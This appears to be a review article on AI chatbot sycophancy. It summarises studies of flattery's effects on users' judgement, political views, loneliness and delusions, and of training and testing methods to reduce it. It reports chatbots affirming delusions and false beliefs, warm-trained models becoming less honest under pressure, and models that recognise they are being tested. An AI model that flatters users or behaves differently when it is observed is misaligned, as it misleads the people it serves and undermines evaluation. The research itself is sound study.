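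Engagement targets, such as the number of messages people send, could also encourage flattery if flattery keeps people coming back. OpenAI looks at patterns of use when it tests new versions of ChatGPT, though that doesn't mean it trains ChatGPT to prolong conversations.

The available evidence suggests that most people don't want more flattery from chatbots. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants used a chatbot without knowing which version they had, then said whether they would prefer the same version or a different one for a later task. The researchers acted on this choice for some participants, so it had real consequences. If anything, people liked a chatbot less when the researchers had made it more sycophantic than usual. Naveed and Fain likewise found that extra flattery didn't reliably raise ratings.

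Competition for ordinary users may therefore keep flattery near its present level instead of pushing it steadily higher. But a target based on total messages gives the most weight to the people who send the most. If some of them respond strongly to flattery, they could influence the target far out of proportion to their number.

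## What does an agreeable chatbot do to judgement and wellbeing?

A flattering chatbot can worsen people's judgement within minutes, mainly by leaving out corrections and counterarguments that would have helped them. Experiments lasting several weeks have found small effects on how people feel about their social lives, but no clear change in mood. The evidence for the most serious harms comes from correlations and individual cases, so it is much harder to tell how far chatbots cause them.

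| Possible harm | Best available evidence |
|---|---|
| Novices keep mistaken beliefs and do worse at a technical task | Experiment |
| People become more certain and more extreme in their politics | Experiment |
| People become less willing to repair a quarrel | Experiment |
| People become slightly less satisfied with their social lives | Experiment |
| Heavy users are lonelier and depend more on the chatbot | Correlation |
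| Users develop delusions or harm themselves | Case reports and chat logs |

### Novices with a flattering assistant

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 undergraduates to repair two faulty machine-learning programs. One predicted which people had high incomes and the other predicted the quality of wines, and the researchers had planted four mistakes in each. The students knew only the basics of machine learning, so they were likely to have some wrong ideas about what needed fixing.

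Each student repaired two programs, one with a sycophantic chatbot and one with a chatbot that tended to correct misconceptions. They had 10 to 15 minutes for each program, and nobody told them that the chatbots differed. Another model, which had the solutions, looked for misconceptions in the students' messages and passed them to the chatbot. Only the sycophantic chatbot had instructions to go along with them.

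The researchers scored the repairs from 0% (the original faulty program) to 100% (all four mistakes fixed). Students averaged 49.3% with the corrective chatbot. They averaged 4.8% with the sycophantic one, which was not reliably better than leaving the program alone.

Students brought misconceptions to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both to a similar degree. But with the sycophantic chatbot, they spent 47.4% of their working time acting on unhelpful advice, compared with 3% with the corrective one. One student suggested an irrelevant fix, received code for it, and spent several messages trying to make that code run. The student later explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

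Before and after each session, students also rated how sure they were that 12 statements about the program were true or false. The corrective chatbot made them less confident in their mistaken beliefs, while the sycophantic one left those beliefs largely unchanged. The number of statements they got right did not differ reliably between the two chatbots, so the corrections mostly changed how strongly students held their beliefs.

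Students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, although 24 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. They noticed that the corrective chatbot gave them more alternative ideas, and they thought they had improved the program more with it. But 17 of the 24 could not describe any difference related to sycophancy. Some said they must have asked the sycophantic chatbot worse questions. A company that judged these chatbots by users' ratings could easily have missed a large difference in results.

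Ordinary chatbots probably do less harm than the experiment suggests. One chatbot had explicit instructions to be sycophantic, and the other received hints from a model that had the answers. Most commercial chatbots have neither. Every student used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the sycophantic one was worse than no help.

### Decisions with and without a chatbot

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* compares chatbot advice with no advice. Its 1,510 American participants each made 10 decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest savings, or how many tedious counting jobs to take on at 25 cents each. Most of the decisions affected what participants earned.

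Participants read about a decision and said which way they were leaning. They then either decided on their own or first talked to one of two versions of a chatbot for up to four minutes. The researchers designed one version to resemble ordinary commercial chatbots. The other had the same instructions, plus an instruction to help people feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards.

To measure how one-sided the advice was, the researchers listed 201 considerations that might affect the decisions. For the counting jobs, for example, good hourly pay is a reason to take on more and boredom is a reason to take on fewer. A language model then read each conversation and marked which considerations the chatbot had raised. Its ratings correlated strongly with those of human readers.

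The researchers next looked at whether advice pushed people further towards what they already favoured. Without a chatbot, people leaning towards a higher choice, such as more counting jobs, chose about one standard deviation more than those leaning towards a lower one. If chatbots only reinforced people's first thoughts, this gap should have grown.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
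|---|---|---|
| Share of considerations that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap between the two groups' choices, in standard deviations | −0.22 | −0.03 |

The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side but still shrank the gap by about a fifth. The more sycophantic version had no detectable effect on the gap. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result for the ordinary chatbot, 82% expected the gap to grow.

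A smaller gap isn't always an improvement, since people can have good reasons to choose differently. But some decisions had a correct answer, such as a tax bill, and on these the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, probably because even a biased adviser can mention something the user hasn't thought of. About 38% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised went against the user's leaning, and some may have been new to the user.

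Extra flattery seems to have reduced this benefit. The more sycophantic chatbot made people more confident in their decisions than the ordinary one did but reduced their errors by less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant. This fits the result for the novice programmers, who gained almost nothing from a chatbot that supported their mistakes.

The advice was about practical decisions, often with small sums at stake, and few people tie their identity to something like a tax estimate. The researchers acknowledge that flattery may do more harm when the subject is personal or political. Cheng and colleagues, for example, found that flattery made people less willing to make up after a quarrel. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* also cites research in which sycophantic answers significantly changed people's decisions. In Naveed and Fain's policy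 discussions and writing task, however, flattery did not detectably change how often people revised their opinions or how good their emails were.

### Political opinions

Politics is a harder test because people often have firm opinions and there is no agreed answer to check them against. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. These experiments produced the finding that people see agreeable chatbots as unbiased.

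In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their view, some with one that challenged it, and some with one that had no special instructions. A comparison group talked about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their opinion on gun control, and how certain they were of it, before and after the conversation. The second experiment used GPT-5 and extended the design to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

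*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that talking to the affirming chatbot made opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made opinions 2.28 points less extreme. These changes are small, though they followed a single short conversation.

The chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to. Iyer takes this to mean that it wasn't being sycophantic. But it may have favoured the user's side while mentioning enough of the other side to cancel the effect, as the ordinary chatbot did in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*.

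The third experiment separated the effect of facts from the effect of validation. Some of the affirming and challenging chatbots gave facts to support their position, and the others only agreed or disagreed. When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to the affirming one ended up with more extreme opinions than people who talked to the challenging one. Without facts, the two groups' opinions did not differ. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

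*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found something similar by a different method. The share of supporting considerations was the best predictor of a chatbot's effect on choices, followed by how much it agreed with the user and then by flattering language. Compliments are therefore probably less harmful than missing counterarguments, and they are much easier to notice.

The way users phrase a question may invite a one-sided answer. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, give the example of one person who asks whether films are getting longer and another who asks whether they are getting shorter. Both are likely to get an encouraging reply. If each looks only at the examples in their own reply, they will become more confident of opposite conclusions, even if every example is true.

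### Three weeks of personal advice

A friend might correct a bad idea that a chatbot supported, so the longer-term effects of flattery depend partly on whether people keep talking to their friends and what they think of those conversations.

Ibrahim and colleagues showed in the first two of four linked studies that an affirming chatbot gives the emotional support and validation that people mainly want from those close to them.

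In the third study, 592 people chose someone they would normally ask for advice, then discussed a personal problem with one of the two chatbots. Those who talked to the affirming chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand them. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small (0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations). The researchers measured what people expected of a later conversation with that person, not how it went.

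The fourth study was the three-week experiment on whom people turn to for advice. People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations with an affirming, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. They chose from topics that involved considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support might do harm. Another group did not use a chatbot for the study.

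Participants rated their satisfaction with their real social lives on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.51 with the affirming chatbot and 5.70 with the neutral one. If we picked one person at random from each group, the affirming chatbot's user would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbot made no difference. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

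Ibrahim and colleagues think people had started to compare their friends with the chatbot. For example, a woman might tell her sister about a problem at work, and the sister might ask questions, misunderstand a detail and disagree about what to do. The conversation may be as good as ever, but it can seem like hard work if a chatbot appeared to understand everything immediately the day before.

The figures fit this explanation. People who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. Among those who used the affirming chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points. Both groups felt about equally understood by other people, so the gap was smaller mainly because people felt better understood by the affirming chatbot than by the neutral one.

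In a statistical analysis, the narrower gap between the chatbot and people's friends accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. Feeling understood by the chatbot did not account for the difference by itself. People seemed to be less satisfied when the chatbot came close to matching their friends, as the comparison theory predicts.

This analysis is weaker evidence than the difference in satisfaction. The gap is calculated by subtracting one score from another, and one of those scores measures how well people feel understood by others. That feeling probably affects satisfaction with social life whether or not anyone compares friends with chatbots, so the gap would be linked to satisfaction either way. And although the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots, they could not randomly assign the gap.

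People who discuss a conflict with a flattering chatbot might think less of the other person afterwards and enjoy their company less. An extra experiment with 1,099 people tested this rival explanation. A single conversation with the affirming chatbot did not make people blame the other person more than a conversation with the neutral one did. This doesn't contradict the finding by Cheng and colleagues about repairing quarrels, because they compared a supportive chatbot with a disapproving one.

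It is unclear whether the affirming chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it, because the group without a chatbot did not take the weekly surveys that measured satisfaction. The researchers had planned this measure in advance but treated it as exploratory.

Compared with the neutral chatbot, the affirming one did not reliably make people less willing to admit they might be wrong, or more likely to think themselves better than average. Rathje and colleagues did find that flattery inflated people's view of themselves, but they measured this after a short conversation.

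Some changes over time may come from familiarity more than flattery, since people felt increasingly understood by the neutral chatbot too. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some used a chatbot with access to their earlier conversations or personal information, and others used one with neither. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on whether it had this information.

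In a pilot for that experiment, the Google DeepMind researchers noticed the model making some conversations more emotional, so they changed its instructions to stop this. Their results therefore apply to a chatbot more restrained than it might otherwise have been.

### Heavy use and loneliness

The best-known trial of chatbots and loneliness varied how people used ChatGPT, but not how much it agreed with them. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Of the 2,539 people who joined, 981 finished.

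On average, those 981 people became slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with others. No group went without a chatbot, so the researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. They point out that holidays or the season could have had the same effect.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial lonelier and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for how lonely and sociable they were at the start. They also reported more emotional dependence, such as distress at being separated from the chatbot, and more compulsive use. But participants chose how long to talk, so ChatGPT may not have caused the loneliness. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and turned to ChatGPT more.

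The trial's results for voice are also less certain than they look. At the same amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But the voices made people use the chatbot for longer (5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text). Comparing people with equal use therefore means comparing, for instance, unusually keen typists with average talkers, which loses some of the benefit of random assignment. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) reports that the trial found no significant effect of the assigned conditions, only the link with heavier use.

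*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined this trial with an analysis of more than 3 million conversations. Researchers at OpenAI and MIT carried out both. Software searched the conversations, without anyone reading them, for emotional signs such as affection, requests for support or pet names.

Emotional use was concentrated in a small share of users. Even among some 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most showed each sign of it in fewer than about 1% of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and in more than half of conversations for a few people. Over time, emotional use held steady or fell for most users but kept rising for a small group.

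In the four-week trial, the people who used ChatGPT most had the clearest rise in dependence and the clearest fall in time with others, a pattern that an average across all participants can hide. Phang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the chatbot's behaviour or events in people's lives led to the increase. Participants who were lonely at the start tended to have more emotional conversations, so loneliness may partly explain the heavy use.

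A trial from November 2026 avoids some of these problems by taking chatbots away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and also saw more people in person and felt better supported.

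Among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the block ended, loneliness was still lower in the two-week group. The block did not detectably change people's emotional state or how long they worked.

This is experimental evidence that using chatbots can make people slightly lonelier, but flattery is probably not the main reason. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that during the block they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have put to the chatbot, and even a blunt chatbot would replace conversations like these.

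The trial also gives a reason to doubt that heavy use explains much of the loneliness. The benefit of stopping was unrelated to how much time people said they had been spending with the chatbot each day. If that time made people lonely, the heaviest users should have benefited most. The benefit was greater for people who had had an account for longer, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking other people.

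### Rare but serious harm

The most alarming evidence comes from people who lost touch with reality. *Position* (2026) describes reports of users who told a chatbot that they were frightened or confused by what was happening to them. The chatbot kept affirming their interpretation instead of suggesting an ordinary explanation. Relatives who read the conversations said that the users came to treat ordinary supportive language as evidence that their interpretation was true.

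A person who is convinced that someone is following them may take a sentence like "it makes sense that you're scared" as confirmation that they're right, even though it only validates the feeling.

Case reports, like the chat logs from people who reported harm, can't show how often this happens or whether the person would have become ill anyway. Researchers could not ethically find out by encouraging delusions in vulnerable people.

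The mild results of the three-week trial do little to rule out such harm. The trial's groups typically had about 340 people. If a flattering chatbot seriously harmed one user in a thousand, a group of that size would have a 71% chance of containing no cases. Among ChatGPT's users, the same rate would mean serious harm to hundreds of thousands of people.

### When validation helps

For people with no friend to ask, the fair comparison is between talking to a chatbot and talking to nobody. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews research on companion chatbots, which are designed for friendship or romance. In experiments, talking to one relieved loneliness for a while, mainly because people felt heard. It helped more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger.

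The review also describes a six-week study in which a companion designed to support wellbeing improved students' emotional and general wellbeing, compared with students who did not receive it. These studies give good reason to think that chatbots can comfort people, but they do not show that a chatbot has to agree with everything to do so.

A person may still do more good than a companion chatbot. In another study in the same review, exchanging daily messages with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than exchanging them with the chatbot. The pairs of people had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

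Isolated people may benefit most from companion chatbots and also be most at risk from them. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites evidence that companions are especially useful to isolated people, but also that heavy, emotionally dependent use can replace human contact and worsen loneliness, particularly for people with little support from others. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use to less human contact and, through that, to lower wellbeing. This link is a correlation, and poor wellbeing could also lead someone to see fewer people and rely on a companion.

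The three-week trial's effects were not detectably stronger for people with few social ties, which is somewhat reassuring. But the researchers recruited a cross-section of American adults, and a trial of isolated people might turn out differently.

Comfort does not necessarily improve a person's life either. Akbulut and colleagues describe an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice about health, work and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. According to the title of Luettgau and colleagues' paper, the advice did not improve participants' wellbeing.

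Throughout the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt better after talking to the affirming chatbot than after talking to the neutral one, and they found the conversations more helpful. But on broader measures of emotional wellbeing, users of the affirming chatbot did no better or worse than people whose chatbot was neutral or challenged them.

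## Can a chatbot disagree and keep its users' trust?

A company that makes its chatbot more candid may lose users to a more flattering competitor. People rated Naveed and Fain's objective chatbot lower than the ordinary one, and companies consult ratings like these when deciding what to release. The risk is smaller if people mainly want warmth, because a chatbot can be warm without agreeing.

Developers can make a chatbot much less sycophantic, and if they choose its training examples carefully, it can probably stay warm without becoming less accurate. There is less evidence on whether users would keep using it.

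### Training for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a friendlier chatbot makes more mistakes. They took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had donated to a public collection. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with more empathy and informal language, while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies.

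| Type of question | Increase in errors after warmth training, in points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, so these increases are substantial. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase on every test was below 10.

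Warmth training reduced accuracy more when users revealed what they felt or believed. The accuracy gap between the warm and original models averaged 7.4 points on plain questions, 11.9 when the user mentioned being sad and 11 when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user said they were feeling down and thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected them, while the warm one sympathised and agreed. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds a medical example. Most models reject the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm one called it "an interesting response".

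The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A company that relied on those tests could have missed the problem. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but the difference in length explained very little of the difference in errors.

To check whether any retraining would have had the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues had the same replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional) and trained three of the models on them. The changes in error rate ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13, so retraining by itself did not seem to be the cause. But the cold replies were more direct as well as less friendly, and a model that learns to be direct may also learn to correct people.

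### Was warmth to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training conversations caused much of the decline in accuracy. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and retrained two versions of each of three small models, one on the original replies and the other on warm rewrites. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models.

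| Type of question | Before retraining | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Trivia | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medical knowledge | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Training on the original replies did as much harm as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues say this happened because the models trained on long, varied conversations but then had to answer single factual questions. Retraining on one kind of text can weaken skills that the text doesn't exercise.

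The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Training on the cold replies did not consistently harm three much larger models, and retraining may harm small models more. Training larger models on the original replies, with no change of tone, would help settle the disagreement.

Shi and colleagues' results are also weak evidence about sycophancy. On their test of agreement with users' opinions, the three models already gave the sycophantic answer about 95% of the time before any retraining, so warmth could hardly have raised that rate.

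In a further experiment, the researchers trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. This time, training for warmth lowered no model's score by more than 3 points on misconceptions, trivia or medical knowledge. This is the best evidence that a chatbot can become warmer without losing factual knowledge.

But the same models became less honest under pressure. One test checks what a model believes, then gives it a reason to say something else. After warm training, the models' honesty scores fell from 50% to 27%, from 31% to 22% and from 68% to 55%. A warm model may still be able to give the right answer but be less likely to do so when someone wants a different one.

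Versions that learned to vary their tone did better on this test, scoring 42%, 51% and 62%. Their training examples were direct for mathematics, firm when a user pressed for agreement, professional for medical questions and warm for emotional support. Shi and colleagues did not train a version on the same examples written in no particular tone, so we can't tell from the results how much of the lost honesty was due to warmth.

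A chatbot can also offer sympathy in place of an answer, without flattering the user. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, one unmodified model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%. The model sometimes referred the user to crisis services instead of answering.

### A warm reply that disagrees

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training chatbots on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. Suppose a user writes that she read her boyfriend's messages while he slept because he has been distant. She found nothing and asks the chatbot to confirm that she was right to look.

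| Part of the reply | Flattering version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Her feelings | You've been carrying so much worry. | Weeks of wondering what is wrong sound exhausting. |
| What she did | You trusted your instincts and did what you needed to do. | It makes sense that you wanted an answer, but reading his messages in secret wasn't fair to him. |
| What the chatbot can't know | He is obviously shutting you out. | I can't tell from this why he has been distant. |
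| What to do next | Keep putting yourself first. | Could you tell him you've noticed the distance and ask what is going on? |

Both versions are sympathetic. In the rewritten one, the chatbot judges only what the user said she did and leaves open the boyfriend's reasons, which she doesn't know either.

Kind wording may make disagreement easier to accept, but the rewritten reply would probably still lose some approval. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues that varied tone, people rated disapproving replies lower even when the tone was warm.

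In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) rewrote users' messages to sound disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies. This produced training examples of staying friendly without giving in. They aimed to prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into producing harmful content, so the method still needs testing against flattery.

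### Retraining Claude on difficult conversations

Anthropic's study of personal guidance found the most sycophantic conversations in relationship advice. Anthropic used the study to design new training for Claude, and identified how users pushed back before Claude gave in. For example, some criticised Claude's first assessment, and others supplied a lot of one-sided detail.

Anthropic then used the same patterns to create artificial conversations about relationships. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour. This meant training could reward a candid reply without relying on users to prefer it.

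To test the result, Anthropic collected real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Anthropic gave part of each one to a new model as though it had written the earlier replies, a technique called prefilling. Models tend to stay consistent with what they have apparently said already, so correcting the sycophancy partway through is harder than answering well from the start.

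Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. It was also less sycophantic on other personal topics, although the artificial conversations were all about relationships.

In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts seemed anxious and clingy, then objected to the answer. An earlier model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts were not clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Opus 4.7's reply was candid without being harsh, and it used what the user had said earlier instead of simply accepting or rejecting the objection.

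The improvement may not be due to the new conversations. Anthropic changes many things between one model and the next, and it acknowledges it cannot say how much this training contributed. To find out, it would need to train two copies of Opus 4.7 that differed only in whether their training included the relationship conversations.

The choice of test conversations could also favour a new model. Some of the older model's failures were probably due to chance, so it might do better on a second attempt. A fair comparison therefore needs fresh replies from both models to the same unfinished conversations. The halved rate also applies to conversations that had already gone wrong, so it doesn't mean that sycophancy in everyday relationship advice fell from 25% to 12.5%.

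Anthropic measured how Claude replied, not whether users liked the replies or came back. The test is good evidence that a company can reduce flattery, but it doesn't show how much approval the company might lose by doing so.

### What the newest system cards report

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. A wet blanket is someone who spoils other people's enthusiasm. A chatbot that found fault with every plan would score well on a test for flattery but still give bad advice.

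Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results on user wellbeing broadly comparable to those of Opus 5. This fits the automated audit of sycophancy, in which Opus 5.5 did slightly better than Opus 5.

OpenAI reported sycophancy figures from live traffic when it released GPT-5. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no heading for sycophancy in the sections on health, hallucinations and alignment. Those sections do include mental health tests with simulated users, and flattery could affect the results. OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists another test, MentalHealthBench. A mental health test may detect a chatbot that confirms a delusion, but it would probably miss one that overpraises a business plan.

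Test results are also harder to trust if a model can tell it is being tested. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5.

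cheema's complaint is that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A model might flatter less in a test than it does with ordinary users, or there might be no difference. Tests that continue real conversations, as Anthropic's did for Opus 4.7, may be harder for a model to recognise.

### What happened when GPT-4o disappeared

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested that the new model was colder, and some said they had lost a companion. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

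The new model, GPT-5, did flatter people less. OpenAI's own figures showed this, and an independent audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), supports them. The researchers held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every conversation. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less, though both behaviors were still substantial.

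The protests show that some people were strongly attached to GPT-4o, but not that its flattery was the reason. GPT-5 also differed in tone and writing style, and users lost a familiar model without warning. Someone who had spent months writing a novel with GPT-4o might have objected even if the new model had been equally flattering. People content with the change had little reason to post about it.

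The 0.1% figure has the opposite weakness. It leaves out people who would have liked GPT-4o back but couldn't choose it without a subscription or didn't bother to select it. Even so, most users evidently carried on without it. With hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% is still several hundred thousand people, enough for a loud protest but too few to make much difference to the company's total number of users.

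### Instructions and personality settings

The easiest way to reduce flattery is to tell the model not to flatter. On one set of opinion questions, GPT-5.4-mini matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time. Naveed and Fain's objective instructions lowered that to 54.8%, which is close to chance.

Instructions worked less well on the older and smaller models that Shi and colleagues tested. They tried eight sets of instructions, including one that explicitly warned against sycophancy. On questions from the same collection that Naveed and Fain used, GPT-4o-mini still gave the sycophantic answer 89.0% of the time with the best set, and a small Llama model did so 77.2% of the time. Newer models may follow such instructions better.

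Instructions can also go too far. A chatbot that never changed its answer would pass every test of resistance to pushback, but would be useless to a user who had found a mistake. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that efforts to reduce sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to change its answer for good reasons. A fair test should therefore include conversations where the user is right.

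Some companies let users choose a chatbot's personality. This respects different tastes, but in the experiment that offered three versions of GPT-4o, more than half of participants chose the sycophantic one. A company could instead let users set the tone while keeping the same standard of accuracy for everyone.

A tone setting can also change the content of a chatbot's answers. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed models to be warm, without retraining them. When users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another, though the effects were less consistent than those of retraining.

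Shi and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply cut its trivia score from 73.2% to 62.0%. Telling it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about factual ones produced its best trivia score. A "friendly" setting could follow the same rule, although many messages contain both a feeling and a factual question.

### Asking again later

Companies could also ask users to rate advice after they have seen how it turned out. Even a small change in which answers users prefer could have a large effect on flattery. In the earlier example, people preferred the agreeable answer only 55% of the time, but strong training raised the rate of flattery from 50% to 88%.

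Suppose one in five of the people who preferred the agreeable answer changes their mind a month later, and nobody switches the other way. The share who prefer the agreeable answer would fall from 55% to 44%. With the same strength of training, the rate of flattery would then fall from 50% to about 8%.

These numbers are illustrative, and real delayed ratings would be harder to interpret. Few people answer a survey about last month's chat, and those who do may have had unusually good or bad results. Users also see only the outcome of the advice they followed. For example, someone who ends a friendship on a chatbot's recommendation never finds out how an apology would have gone.

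Delayed ratings would still miss harm that users don't notice. Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief, and a month may not be long enough for them to notice the mistake. Anthropic proposes interviewing people some time after Claude advises them. An interviewer can ask what happened, which is more informative than asking whether the user is still pleased.

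When companies can measure an outcome, they don't have to rely on users' opinions. The novice programmers who worked with a sycophantic assistant rated it about as highly as a corrective one, but the programs they repaired were far worse. A company could run tests like this before each release and reject a version that people like more but that helps them less. Personal advice is harder to score, but a company can at least check whether replies mention the other person's point of view or an important risk.

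### Pressure from outside

Some officials have begun to treat flattery as a safety problem. In December 2025, attorneys general from dozens of US states and territories wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies about sycophantic and delusional replies. They asked for safeguards, including independent audits. Such a letter warns companies that existing consumer protection law may apply, but it does not create new legal duties.

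Auditors would have to test the product that people use. Researchers usually test models through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports that the same models behaved very differently through the API and in the ChatGPT interface. When the researchers repeated their API tests two months later, one model's behaviour had completely reversed, so a single audit could be out of date within two months.
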